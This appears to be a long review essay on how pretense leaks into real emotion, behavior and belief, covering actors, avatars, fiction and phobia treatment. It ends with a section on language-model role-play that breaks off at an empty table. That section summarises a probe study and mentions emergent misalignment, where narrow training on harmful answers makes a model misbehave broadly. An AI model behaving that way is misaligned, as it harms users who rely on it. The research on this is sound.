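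Matravers later took a different position. According to Scarantino, he argued in 1998 that emotions motivate people only when those people confront an event directly, and not when they encounter it through a representation such as a book or film. In a review of Matravers's 2014 book *Fiction and Narrative*, Lamarque (2016) explains how Matravers developed this idea there. A confrontation happens in a person's immediate surroundings, where action is usually possible. A representation depicts something that happens elsewhere, happened in the past or never happened at all. Someone in Moscow in 1812 could run from Napoleon's troops, but a reader of *War and Peace* or a work of history can't.

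Philosophers who debate the case of Charles and the slime compare him unfairly with someone who flees a real danger. A fairer comparison is with someone watching a documentary about a war, who doesn't flee either, despite believing it.

Lamarque objects that the difference between the real and the made-up goes deeper than the difference between what people can and can't act on. Suppose someone shouts that there is a bear behind you. You have heard only a sentence, which is a representation, but you could still run. Whether you do depends on whether you believe the shout is a warning or part of a game. Similarly, if you turn round and see a bear that might be a man in a costume, you could run, and whether you do depends on which you believe it is.

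The virtual obedience experiments test Matravers's earlier claim better than novels can, because participants could affect what happened to the character. They could refuse to shock her, delay, or help her with the answers. If audiences don't help only because they know they can't, people should help once they can. Some participants did, but 17 of 23 in the first experiment and 34 of 40 in the second gave every shock.

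Those participants may still have had some motivation to help. Most of the people in Milgram's version also continued to the end, even though they thought they were hurting a real man, so we can't infer people's motives from their obedience in either study. We also can't measure the leak by comparing how many people refused, because the virtual woman protested less violently than Milgram's actor did, and Slater's experimenter told participants that they could stop whenever they wanted.

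The people who quit are also hard to classify. Quitting spares the virtual woman further shocks, but it also ends the participant's discomfort, just as closing a frightening book does. Stressing the right answer is better evidence of a wish to help, since it is aimed at her. Walton could still call it a move in the game, like rescuing an ally in a video game. That reply works less well for the people who had to remind themselves that nobody was being hurt, because someone comfortably playing a game does not need such reminders.

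Matravers's 1991 claim therefore has some support, since an opportunity to help brings out behavior that a film cannot. But the lack of an opportunity does not fully explain why audiences stay in their seats. A theatergoer watching a murder on stage could climb up to intervene or phone the police from the foyer, and these acts would be pointless only because the murder is not real.

### What holds people back

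Pretense readily leaks into reflexes and hesitation, even in adults who know that what they see is unreal. People also often manage their feelings, though they can do this without quarantine failing. Deliberate action on pretended content is very rare. The closest example in these experiments is the participant who told the experimenter that the virtual woman wasn't answering, but the experimenter also had a part in the scenario.

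Belief best explains this limit. To call an ambulance, a person has to think about where to send it and what it could do, which means using their beliefs about what is actually happening. A flinch requires no such thinking. Hesitation falls in between, because a person can know that a step is safe and still take it slowly.

Effortful control matters most for hesitation. Scarantino thinks that Charles restrains an urge to flee. To illustrate how motives can be held back, he describes a hungry dog that stops looking for food when a bear appears. The dog is still hungry, but survival takes priority. If he is right about Charles, belief and control work together, with belief giving people the reason to override the urge.

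The interviews from the virtual obedience experiment partly support this account. Participants used their knowledge that the woman was unreal to control a feeling, but they described making an effort to continue the shocks, not to stop themselves from rescuing her. This suggests that people need effort to overcome their hesitation about giving shocks, while believing the woman is unreal is usually enough to keep them from attempting a rescue.

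A few interview remarks are weak evidence, and a direct test would be to distract people. *Height Simulation in a Virtual Reality CAVE System* describes a suitable task, in which participants climb a virtual lookout tower with platforms at 18, 28, 35 and 50 meters and press a button when they don't want to go any higher. If frightened people keep climbing through effort, they should stop at a lower platform when they also have to do mental arithmetic. If effort also keeps people from acting deliberately on a fiction, distracted viewers should occasionally reach for the phone when they see a murder on screen, which would be surprising.

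## What remains after the story or role is over

Most reactions that researchers record in films, games and virtual rooms happen during the pretense. Fisher divides the effects that outlast it into two kinds. In immediate contagion, a state carries on after the imagining stops. A filmgoer may still be jumpy on the way home from a horror film, for example. In delayed contagion, the person drops the state and it returns later. An actor may come offstage, feel like himself again, and find days afterwards that he is thinking like his character.

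Fisher explains immediate contagion by arguing that the closer an imagined state comes to the real one, the harder it is to give up. Imagining usually differs from the real state, mainly because it rarely leads to action. But actors and video game players do act on what they imagine, and a convincing performance may require taking on a character's attitudes much as if they were one's own. This could explain why the writer Isaac Butler, as a young actor, stared at his dorm room wall for hours after performances, "trying to come back to normal". It fits the filmgoer less well, since watching a film involves no acting. A simpler explanation that fits both is that strong feelings take time to subside, whatever caused them.

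Fisher thinks delayed contagion comes from habit. People form habits of thought as well as of movement, such as checking for their keys whenever they leave the house. An actor who takes on a character's outlook at every rehearsal may form a habit that something outside the theatre can later trigger. If Fisher is right, the length of a play's run should matter more than how moving the part is. A character's walk should also return more often than the character's opinions about matters that never come up in the script.

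According to Fisher, two things limit contagion. One is imaginative resistance, people's inability or unwillingness to adopt a repugnant moral outlook even in imagination, which keeps that outlook from leaking into how they feel and act. But actors play murderers for months and mostly don't become murderous, so Fisher adds that quarantine is partly something people do, as well as a barrier the mind provides. An actor can hold back from a role, though the performance may suffer.

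Actors can also take steps to leave a role behind afterwards. Drama therapists, who have patients play roles as part of treatment, help them do this through "de-roling". Patients may wear a mask or costume for the role, or deliberately step into and out of the space where the drama happens. Some explicitly give up the role at the end and name ways they differ from the person they played. Fisher suggests that actors report contagion so often partly because theatre and film use such routines less.

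That is plausible, but actors also repeat their roles far more than patients do, so repetition alone could explain the difference. Fisher relies on a handbook's description of de-roling, not on a trial of it. A theatre could run a trial by teaching the routine to half of a cast and asking every actor's housemates about the actor's behavior. Taking off a costume presumably cannot erase a habit, but it might tie the habit to the costume, so that the habit doesn't appear when the actor is out of costume.

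### What actors report

Suzanne Burgoyne, Karen Poulin and Ashley Rearden interviewed student actors for *The Impact of Acting on Student Actors* (1999). They called it "boundary blurring" when actors felt a character's traits mixing with their own. Fisher quotes one of the students, Allen, who had played a character with a distinctive walk. Allen would catch himself walking that way across campus, with the character's "bad attitude" toward everything he saw, and wonder whether it had gone too far.

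Habit explains the walk well. The attitude is harder to interpret, because a student in a bad mood who has just noticed himself walking like his character may blame the character for the mood too. Allen also said that an actor sometimes forgets who he is and loses himself in the character. Even then, the actor would realize what he was doing and worry about it.

ArtsHub's *Out of character* reports a more worrying case from an acting teacher. A gentle, polite student became rude and aggressive while he was playing one of the men in a re-enactment. The teacher's report is useful because the student might not have noticed the change himself. But teachers are more likely to remember the students who changed, and some students become rude for a few weeks for reasons unrelated to a role.

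Quantitative research has not yet shown how common such changes are. Backstage's *Are Actors More Emotionally Vulnerable?* summarizes a study in which Thomson and Jaque compared actors with a control group. The actors were more emotionally self-aware and secure, but no better at getting over unresolved trauma or loss. When asked about past traumatic events, they were more likely to fall silent, hesitate or become confused. The researchers had speculated that acting out other people's conflicts would help actors resolve their own, but apparently it had not. The comparison can't show that roles harm actors, because people who are already vulnerable may be drawn to the profession.

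For *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet* (2019), Steven Brown, Peter Cockett and Ye Yuan scanned the brains of trained actors as they answered questions, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as Romeo or Juliet. When the actors answered in character, activity fell in parts of the frontal cortex that people use when thinking about themselves. The researchers suggested that this might reflect a loss of self. But some of the same drop appeared when the actors answered as themselves in a British accent, so it may not require a loss of self. The scans also ended with the acting, so they can't show whether any effects of playing the role lasted.

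Researchers could measure blurring better with the "cognitive porousness" scale from *Identity Fusion between Imaginary Characters and Oneself During Moral Dilemmas* (Holmes, Zhang and Francis, 2025), which assesses how easily the pretend affects the real. If actors completed it before casting, during the run and a month after the final performance, researchers could separate the effects of a role from traits the actors already had.

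### Do immersed actors half believe?

Jim Carrey played the comedian Andy Kaufman in the film *Man on the Moon*. According to a friend, Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of shooting, and otherwise he was either Kaufman or Tony Clifton, one of Kaufman's alter egos. Afterwards he had trouble getting out of the Clifton role and would wake up as him. Philosophers call this kind of absorption imaginative immersion, and they disagree about whether an immersed person is still only imagining.

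Schellenberg (2013), in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, argues that quarantine partly breaks down in immersion. A child deep in a game of being a talented wizard may begin to take it to be true that she is one. Schellenberg concludes that imagining and belief lie on a continuum, like the shades between yellow and red. A state moves along the continuum as it loses the typical effects of imagining and gains those of belief, and a good actor can move quickly in both directions. This would explain why people slip into a role without noticing when, and why it is hard to say whether Carrey imagined that he was Kaufman or believed it.

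In *The Imagination Box*, Liao and Doggett (2014) reply that the continuum explains neither. They describe a mother whose daughter drags her into a game of cops and robbers. At first she plays half-heartedly, believing that she is a mother pretending to be a cop. Gradually she becomes absorbed in the game and imagines that she *is* a cop. Her attitude changes from belief to imagining, and its content also changes, from a thought about the game to a thought within it. A continuum between the two attitudes does not explain the change in content.

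They also point out that immersed people keep track of reality. When Carrey played Kaufman, he performed for the camera, though Kaufman was not making a film in those scenes. Daniel Day-Lewis, who played a paralyzed man in *My Left Foot*, demanded help moving around the set but not help using the bathroom. In an experiment by Claire Golomb and Regina Kuersten, an adult at a pretend picnic with three- and four-year-olds actually bit into a Playdough cookie. The children were shocked, and one asked how it tasted. If they had half believed the Playdough was a cookie, it is hard to see why eating it would have surprised them.

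Liao and Doggett suggest that immersion depends on attention, since an immersed person still knows they are imagining but has stopped thinking about it. In *Imaginative Immersion, Regulation, and Doxastic Mediation*, Chasid argues that anyone following a story has to imagine what it presents as true, but can do this with or without forming explicit beliefs about how to do it. Someone who needs no such beliefs has less to remind them that they are following a story.

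Schellenberg gives a partial answer by saying that a child pretending to be a crocodile keeps a background belief that her "jaws" are really her arms. A similar belief could explain the shock at the picnic. But if ordinary beliefs still guide what the child does, it isn't clear what the half-belief adds. The attention account describes performances better, but it does not explain Carrey's mornings, since he presumably had not been attending to Tony Clifton in his sleep. Habit explains those mornings more easily, if the friend's story is accurate.

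The dispute affects how actors should leave a role. If immersed actors half believe that they are their characters, they need to correct a mistake, and naming the differences between themselves and the role is a sensible way to do it. If they have only stopped attending to the truth, they will attend to it again when the play ends, and only moods and habits will be left to deal with. Allen's account could fit either possibility, since forgetting who one is may mean half believing that one is someone else, or only not thinking about oneself for a while.

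### Borrowed bodies

Researchers can rarely assign actors to parts at random, but they can randomly assign people avatars, the bodies they control in a virtual world. The Proteus effect is people's tendency to behave as they would expect someone who looks like their avatar to behave. In the original experiments, published by Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson in 2007, people with attractive avatars revealed more about themselves than people with unattractive ones, and people with tall avatars bargained more confidently than people with short ones.

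Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009), in *The proteus effect*, tested whether an avatar still affects people's behavior after they stop using it. Each participant spent about 15 minutes in immersive virtual reality, using a short or tall avatar, with someone secretly working for the researchers. The two then negotiated face to face, and participants who had used a tall avatar still bargained more aggressively. By then they could see that they were no taller than before, so this is a clear case of leakage. Stanford Magazine's *Seeing Is Believing* describes a similar result: people who had used attractive avatars later chose more attractive partners on a mock dating website.

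Yee and colleagues also found that players with taller and more attractive avatars performed better in an online game. This evidence is weaker because the avatars were not randomly assigned.

A meta-analysis of 46 experiments found an average correlation of .24 between an avatar's characteristics and its user's behavior or attitudes, so the avatar accounted for about 6% of the variation. A later one of 56 experiments found almost the same average, and larger effects in virtual reality than on flat screens. But results in the earlier analysis ranged from .02 to .76, and smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which often happens when researchers don't publish studies that found no effect. A statistical correction for this reduced the average to .18, or about 3% of the variation.

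Social priming also had a good average effect before large preregistered studies tested it, and some psychologists explain the Proteus effect as priming. On their view, a tall avatar brings to mind ideas about tall people. Yee and Bailenson argue instead that people observe their avatar as if from outside and infer from it how to act. They found that using an avatar changed behavior more than watching one did, which supports their explanation, but the Proteus effect still needs testing in studies as large as those that social priming failed.

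The timing of the measurements is the more serious problem for the study of leakage. Only five of the 46 experiments measured behavior after participants had stopped using the avatar. In many of the others, people with a confident-looking avatar acted confidently while they were using it, which may just be part of playing the role, as when an actor playing a king speaks loudly. The follow-up in the bargaining experiment was also immediate. *The Proteus Effect*, a review of this research by Jacquemin, Gräf and Shayan (2025), lists the long-term consequences of using avatars as a topic for future work.

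### Arguing for a view one does not hold

Debaters and actors often have to defend opinions they think are wrong. Irving Janis and Bert King found in the 1950s that people who improvised a speech for a position they disagreed with moved toward it, and moved further than people who only heard the speech.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) ran the best-known follow-up, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, which paid people $1 or $20 to call tedious tasks fun. Participants later rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. According to the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, a control group that had told no lie averaged −0.45, and the $1 group averaged +1.35. The $20 group rated the tasks about as low as the controls did.

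Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In his account, the $20 group avoided it because the money gave them an obvious excuse for lying. The experiment is a borderline case of pretense, because the listener did not know the speaker was pretending. After deceiving someone, people may feel a need to justify themselves that they would not feel after a school debate.

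Later researchers usually asked participants to write an essay for a position they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. They varied choice rather than payment, stressing to some participants that writing the essay was voluntary and instructing others to write it. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change in the people who felt free to refuse, because they can't justify the essay by saying they were told to write it. In an experiment by Croyle and Cooper (1983), students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote in favor of one. Attitudes changed more when the students had a choice. The difference was very large, at 2.40 standard deviations, but each group had only ten people.

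Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Stressing that participants had a choice made no significant difference to their attitudes, but people who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay.

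This counts against the usual explanation but not against the leak itself. Arguing for a view apparently makes people more favorable to it, whether or not they feel free to refuse, probably because people who have to find arguments for higher fees find some they think are good. If so, this is partly what Fisher calls export, in which people keep an attitude because it seems to them to fit the facts, and doing so is reasonable. Some participants may also have adjusted their answers to match what they had just written. A follow-up a month later would help rule that out, because people would have less reason to be consistent with a half-forgotten essay.

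### False facts from true-to-life stories

People also learn about the world from fiction. A reader of a realistic novel set in Paris can reasonably learn where the Louvre is. But nothing in a story marks which background details are accurate.

Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis had students at Yale and Princeton read a story in which characters made dubious general claims, for instance about health (*What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, 1997). The story was set either at the students' own university or at the other one. Only students who read about the other university became more inclined to accept the claims. The researchers concluded that readers accept what a story tells them unless something prompts them to examine it, and that a familiar setting prompts them to do so. This is close to the Spinozan account of belief.

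Christian Wheeler, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (1999) repeated the experiment three times. Their readers also became more accepting of the claims, but a familiar setting did not reduce the effect. The evidence is therefore stronger for the basic effect than for the original explanation of it.

Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues tested factual knowledge rather than opinions. Students read short stories that contained errors, such as the wrong name for a country's capital, and later took a general knowledge test. They gave the stories' wrong answers more often than students who had not read those errors, and often thought they had known these "facts" before the experiment. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2013) found that prior knowledge does not always prevent this. Their participants answered the questions two weeks before reading the stories, and some later repeated a story's error on a question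 they had first answered correctly and with high confidence.

In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) tested several ways to keep readers from picking up false information from stories. Warning students that the stories might contain errors did not help. Following the plot may have left them too little attention to spare, so the researchers gave other students simpler stories, written for sixth-graders, but that didn't help either. Having students press a key whenever they noticed an error did help, though they still picked up some of the mistakes.

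More specific warnings work better. Andrew Butler and colleagues (2009) had students read accurate historical texts and watch clips from popular history films that partly contradicted the texts. A week later, students often remembered the film's version as having come from the text. Warning them about the particular error before the clip substantially reduced these mistakes.

These results explain why remembering that "it's only a story" does little to protect readers from false facts. The students already knew they were reading fiction. But readers can't tell from that alone which statements are false, and most background statements in realistic fiction are true. To avoid picking up errors, they would have to check every sentence, which would make most novels much less enjoyable.

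Time may even strengthen the effect. In *Persuasive effects of fictional narratives increase over time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter measured readers' beliefs immediately after a story and again two weeks later, and found that the story's influence had grown. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty had recovered by the second test. One explanation is that people forget where a claim came from before they forget the claim itself, and so lose their reason to doubt it.

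This result needs more replication before anyone concludes that stories generally become more persuasive with time. It also concerns agreement with broad claims, whereas a single wrong answer, such as the wrong capital for a country, is more likely to be forgotten, as isolated facts usually are, unless the person repeats it.

### Which residues last

This table lists the longest durations that the evidence above covers. In most cases researchers stopped measuring at that point, so the effect may have lasted longer.

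| What remains | How long | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a performance | Hours | Actors' recollections |
| A character's walk or outlook | Days or more | Interviews and anecdotes, with no estimate of how common it is |
| Behavior that suits an avatar | Minutes | Randomized experiments, but few took measurements after the avatar was gone |
| A shift toward a view one has argued for | Minutes | A preregistered experiment in 39 laboratories |
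| False claims from stories and films | One to two weeks | Several controlled experiments, though the growth over time is less certain |

The best evidence for lasting effects concerns false claims picked up from fiction, although actors who lose themselves in a role attract much more attention. These claims leak out of the fiction, but this isn't contagion in Gendler's sense, because the reader ends up believing them. That may be why they last. Allen would realize that he was walking like someone else, and a filmgoer knows why a dark street suddenly seems threatening. But a wrong date from a historical film feels the same as a correct one, so the person has no reason to discard it.

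## How much leakage is normal in human pretense

Most people have cried at a film or picked up a wrong date from a novel, and nobody concludes that they have lost touch with reality. Some leakage is normal, but "normal" can mean three different things. Leakage can be *common*, meaning most people show it; *harmless*, meaning it does not make the person's life worse; or *excused*, meaning other people don't criticize the person for it.

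A leak can meet one of these standards and fail another. People often pick up false facts from stories, and others excuse this, mostly because nobody notices. But someone who acts on a false claim about an illness may come to harm. A passenger who talks aloud to an imaginary companion on a bus harms nobody, yet other passengers may well change seats.

Philosophers have thought most about which leakage people excuse. Friend observes that we criticize a spectator whose rage at Iago interferes with her personal life. Imagining that your partner is having an affair does not justify being angry with him, and imagining burglars does not justify calling the police. Strong feeling can be appropriate, though. Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's novel *Half of a Yellow Sun* rightly moves readers more than a dry newspaper report on the Nigerian Civil War would. In these examples, people excuse a strong feeling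 about a story more readily than a small injustice to a real person. These judgments are one philosopher's, and a survey could check how widely people share them.

### Leakage that helps people

Therapists rely on leakage when they treat phobias by imaginal exposure. If imagination were perfectly quarantined from real feeling, imagining a dog could not make anyone less afraid of real dogs.

*Active-imaginal exposure* (Rentz, Powers and colleagues, 2003) compared three half-hour treatments for 82 people with a dog phobia, most of them students. One group approached and stroked real dogs. Another sat with their eyes closed and imagined doing so. The third acted the scene out, walking up to an imaginary dog, telling it to stay and stroking its fur. The researchers based the imaginary dogs on the real ones, so if a real dog had wagged its tail, the imaginary one did too.

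Everyone then faced a real dog in a test that began ten feet away and ended with a hand in the dog's mouth. Fear fell reliably in 73.1% of those who had handled real dogs, 62.1% of those who had acted and 51.9% of those who had only imagined. The differences were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect anything except large differences. It also had no untreated group, and all the participants had learned to read dogs' behavior beforehand, which may have helped them whichever group they were in. More than a third did not return for the follow-up four weeks later.

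The acted treatment is especially relevant because it is full pretense, while most research on imagining covers only mental images. Some participants said acting made the dog more realistic, and others felt silly.

*Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias* (2008), a meta-analysis of 33 randomized trials, found that treatments using the real object or situation worked better at first than imaginal exposure, virtual reality and other substitutes, but no better at follow-up.

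Laboratory experiments can show more precisely whether the imagined content is what reduces fear. Reddan, Wager and Schiller (2018), in *Attenuating Neural Threat Expression with Imagination*, first taught people to fear a sound. According to Mount Sinai's *New Research Suggests Your Imagination Really Can Set You Free From Fear* (2018), 68 participants heard two sounds, one of which came with an uncomfortable electric shock. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups:

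- **Real extinction:** participants heard the sounds again without shocks.
- **Imagined extinction:** participants played the sounds in their heads.
- **No extinction:** participants imagined birds singing and rain falling.

To revive the fear, the researchers next gave everyone four shocks without warning and played the original sounds again. They measured skin conductance throughout and scanned participants' brains during each phase. Imagining the sound reduced the bodily and neural signs of threat as much as hearing it did, while participants who had imagined birds and rain still showed those signs. The bird-and-rain group had also spent time in the laboratory without shocks, so neither the passing of time nor imagining in general can explain the improvement.

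Imagined and real extinction both engaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps people suppress learned fear. Imagined extinction worked better in people whose auditory cortex was more active, which suggests that it helped to imagine the sound much as if hearing it.

In a newer experiment with a less clear result, Lyons, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning*) taught 28 students to fear two letters by pairing each with mild shocks. A third letter was always safe. The students then imagined one feared letter and the safe one, without shocks. Imagining the feared letter made them more afraid and raised their skin conductance, although they reported afterwards that almost none of these trials had included a shock. This looks like a belief-discordant response, but some students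 may still have been expecting a shock at the time.

When the students saw the letters again, they were about as afraid of the feared letter they had imagined as of the feared letter they had not. Skin conductance did not differ significantly between the two either. Only activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differed significantly. The researchers take this difference as a sign of successful extinction, but a patient would presumably want to feel less afraid. One possible explanation is that the students applied what they had learned to both letters, since their fear of both seems to have shrunk relative to their fear of the safe letter.

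Even successful treatment may not erase a fear. In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, participants unlearned a fear by imagining, but it came back after two unexpected shocks and then faded again.

Imagining can also create fear. *Fear in the Theater of the Mind* reports three small experiments in which people learned to fear something they had only imagined. The same leakage can relieve a phobia or help start one, so the amount that gets through doesn't by itself show whether a person's quarantine is healthy.

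### Where fear and fantasy become disorders

Clinicians have to decide when a fear is no longer ordinary. *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* describes the criteria for a specific phobia in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The person has an intense fear of a particular object or situation and actively avoids it or endures it with intense anxiety. The fear must be out of proportion to the danger and cause significant distress or make it harder for the person to function.

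The previous edition also required people to recognize that their fear was excessive, so a phobia had to conflict with the person's own beliefs. The current criteria drop this requirement, so someone who sincerely thinks that household spiders are deadly can have a phobia too.

Distress, avoidance and duration are more useful than proportion for judging whether fear of fiction is normal. A monster in a film poses no danger, so any fear of it is out of proportion. Sleeping badly for a night after a horror film is ordinary, but someone who still won't go upstairs alone a year later may need help. For people under 18, a diagnosis requires symptoms that have lasted at least six months, and *Assessment and management of anxiety disorders in children and adolescents* explains that this is meant to prevent clinicians from diagnosing passing fears.

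Phobias also show that something common can still harm the people who have it. *Combined Fainting and Psychogenic Non-epileptic Seizures as Significant Therapy Hurdles* cites a meta-analysis whose median estimate was that 7.2% of people, or about one in 14, have a specific phobia at some point in their lives.

Daydreaming is much more common. *Impact of Maladaptive Daydreaming on Grade Point Average* repeats an estimate that 96% of Americans do it. People use fantasy to plan, try out roles and comfort themselves, but *Introducing the addictive daydreaming scale* reports that for some people it becomes compulsive and displaces healthier ways of coping. The psychologist Eliezer Somer named this pattern maladaptive daydreaming.

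Maladaptive daydreaming is not yet an official diagnosis. *Maladaptive daydreaming should be included as a dissociative disorder in psychiatric manuals* proposes criteria that include vivid, absorbing fantasies in episodes of at least 30 minutes that total an hour or more a day, on most days for six months. Some episodes last four or five hours. The person must also show at least two further signs, such as preferring the fantasy to real life, pacing or whispering dialogue while daydreaming, or repeatedly failing to cut down.

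Maladaptive daydreamers don't necessarily confuse fantasy with fact. The clinical interview in *Differential diagnosis between maladaptive daydreaming and ADHD* requires distress or impairment, and it rules out people whose problems are better explained by a psychotic disorder. A daydreamer could therefore keep fantasy completely separate from belief and still lose much of the day to it. Some of the harm is leakage, as when people feel worthless compared with the ideal self they imagine. But much of it comes from the lost hours, as it might with five hours of chess a day, and a measure of leakage alone would not include that harm.

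### A ratio for comparing fiction with reality

To compare leakage in feeling with leakage in action, researchers need to put both on one scale. The leakage ratio is a simple way to do this, though it is not an established psychological measure:

**L = (F − N) / (R − N)**

F is people's average response to some content when they take it as fiction, R is their response when they take it as real, and N is their response to neutral content. Subtracting N removes whatever people would have felt or done anyway. If the fiction affects people no more than neutral content does, L is 0. If it affects them as much as reality, L is 1. L is above 1 when the fiction has a stronger effect than reality, and negative when it has the opposite effect from reality.

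Suppose that viewers watch a man collapse in a corridor. Some think that they are seeing live footage from the next room, and others think that it is a scene from a drama. A comparison group watches an empty corridor. The figures in this table are invented:

| Invented measure | Neutral (N) | Fiction (F) | Real (R) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern, rated from 0 to 10 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Share of viewers who go for help | 0% | 1% | 80% | 0.01 |

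For concern, L is (6 − 1) / (7 − 1), or 0.83. For going to help, it is (1 − 0) / (80 − 0), or about 0.01. Calling the scene fiction removes about a sixth of the concern but nearly all of the attempts to help. The average of the two ratios, 0.42, is far from both. Even a low ratio can be worrying if the action is harmful enough. One viewer in 100 running for help is a nuisance, but theatres would close if one actor in 100 really stabbed a colleague.

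The ratio becomes unreliable when R is close to N, and it cannot be calculated when they are equal. In the experiment by Sperduti and colleagues with labeled video clips, negative clips raised average skin conductance by only about 0.10 when labeled real and 0.08 when labeled fiction, so L is 0.8. If the fiction figure had been 0.02 lower, L would have been 0.6, and if it had been 0.02 higher, L would have been 1.

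The choice of scale matters too, as the dog phobia study shows. A similar ratio would divide the improvement from imagining a dog by the improvement from handling a real one:

- 0.71, from the share of people whose fear fell reliably;
- 0.62, from the average fall in fear on a scale from 0 to 100;
- 0.49, from effect sizes, which divide the fall in fear by how much people's ratings varied.

All three describe the same treatments, and all three are calculated as if nobody would have improved without treatment, because the study had no untreated group to supply N. If fear would have fallen by 5 points anyway, the 0.62 would become 0.54. Rating scales also stop at a maximum, so if real footage already pushes most viewers to 10 out of 10, R cannot go any higher and L will be too large.

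For the most serious actions, researchers often cannot measure R ethically. They should not make people believe they are seriously injuring a stranger to find out how many would stop. Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute, because they are often wrong about their own reactions. In such cases it is better to report F and N and leave out the ratio.

Participants who doubt that the content is fictional can also distort the ratio. Suppose the true ratio is 0.8, but three in ten people in the fiction group think the content is real and respond accordingly. The measured ratio will be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.86. Researchers should therefore ask participants whether they believed what they were told about the content.

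### Duration, reminders and age

Two people may respond equally strongly during a film but very differently a week later. A baseline therefore needs measurements at several times, chosen to suit the channel. An hour may be long enough to track a mood, but a false claim from a story can become more persuasive over two weeks.

A baseline should also record what happens when someone reminds the person that the content is pretend. The reminder can help a reader absorbed in a story regain some distance. If the response doesn't change, the person may already have had the truth in mind or may not believe the reminder, so researchers need to ask which it is.

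Reminders can also change one response without changing another. In some conditioning experiments, researchers told people that no more shocks would follow a picture that had signaled a shock. People stopped sweating more when they saw the picture, but they still disliked it. A researcher who measured only sweating would have concluded that the reminder had worked completely.

Whether a behavior is normal depends partly on age. A four-year-old who wants company after imagining a monster is behaving normally, but a 40-year-old who cannot stay alone for the same reason might need help. Research on adults has also relied heavily on young people. The average age was about 19 in the dog phobia study and 20 in the experiment with letters, and many other studies used students. Much less is known about whether people in their sixties respond to pretense in the same way.

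### A profile of ordinary leakage

Every row of the table except the last describes adults. The table gives a ratio only where researchers have measured all three quantities well enough for the ratio to be meaningful.

| Channel | Usual leakage | How long it lasts | Effect of a reminder | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | High, with L around 0.9 for unpleasant clips and pictures | Usually hours at most | Weakens it a little | Moderate for brief material, low for novels and long films |
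| Bodily response | Present, but with no stable ratio | Probably minutes | Unclear | Low |
| Hesitation | Common at virtual heights and in pretend harm | Fades with practice | Helps people act despite it | Moderate that it happens, low for its size |
| Deliberate action on the content | Close to none | Too rare to say | Seldom needed | High that it is rare, low for any exact rate |
| Belief | Some false claims get through | At least a week or two | Specific warnings help, general ones do not | Fairly high |
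| Habit and learned fear | Small after a single episode, larger after repeated imagining | Days to weeks, sometimes longer | Probably little | Moderate for treating fear, low for acting roles |
| Young children's fear and hesitation | Strong in a minority | Minutes in experiments, though bedtime fears can last years | Often fails to reassure them | Moderate that it happens, low for how common it is |

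Hesitation would be the easiest gap to fill, because researchers could measure R without deceiving or endangering anyone. Participants could cross the same plank at a real height, at a virtual height, and on the floor without a headset. They should wear a safety harness in all three conditions, because it would make them bolder at the real height. Researchers could then measure how much longer people took at each height than on the floor. Dividing the extra time at the virtual height by the extra time at the real one would give a leakage ratio for an action.

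## Judging language models by the human baseline

Psychologists study whether the roles actors play and the stories readers read affect anything outside the fiction, and researchers have begun to ask the same about language models. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further to reply as a helpful assistant. If a user asks it to play Charles Darwin in 1882, it will deny knowing about DNA, but it can explain DNA as soon as the user ends the game.

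For a language model, role-play means continuing a text as a particular character would. Either its context or its weights can lead it to do this. The context is the text the model reads during one conversation, including its instructions, any story and its own earlier replies. If someone deletes that text, the model is exactly as it was before. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes them and so can affect every later conversation. People have no such clear division, because anything they experience may leave a trace in memory.

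### What a model represents as true while it plays Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays someone with outdated beliefs comes to represent those beliefs as true. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B. Of the 15 characters, ten were historical people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

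For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a difference in how the model treats the two sets probably comes from the role.

The researchers changed the models in five ways:

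- They wrote an instruction describing the character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- They put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life into the context, in the first person and without the character's name.
- They fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character.
- They used Open Character Training, a longer procedure. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's voice and outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character.
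- For comparison, they used models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful answers alters a model's behavior broadly.

Asking a model in character what it believes would be little use, since it would answer as the character, so the researchers used truth probes. These are simple statistical classifiers applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. The researchers trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning can change how a model encodes truth, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

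They also ran two behavioral tests. In one, they put the false claim in the model's previous reply, then wrote "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

The models took on most of the roles convincingly. With the written instruction, Llama answered every question about details such as name and birthplace as the character. It did so in 98% of answers after fine-tuning, but in only 50% with 32 biographical answers in its context. The table shows what happened to the false claims in the versions of Llama with changed weights.

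| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
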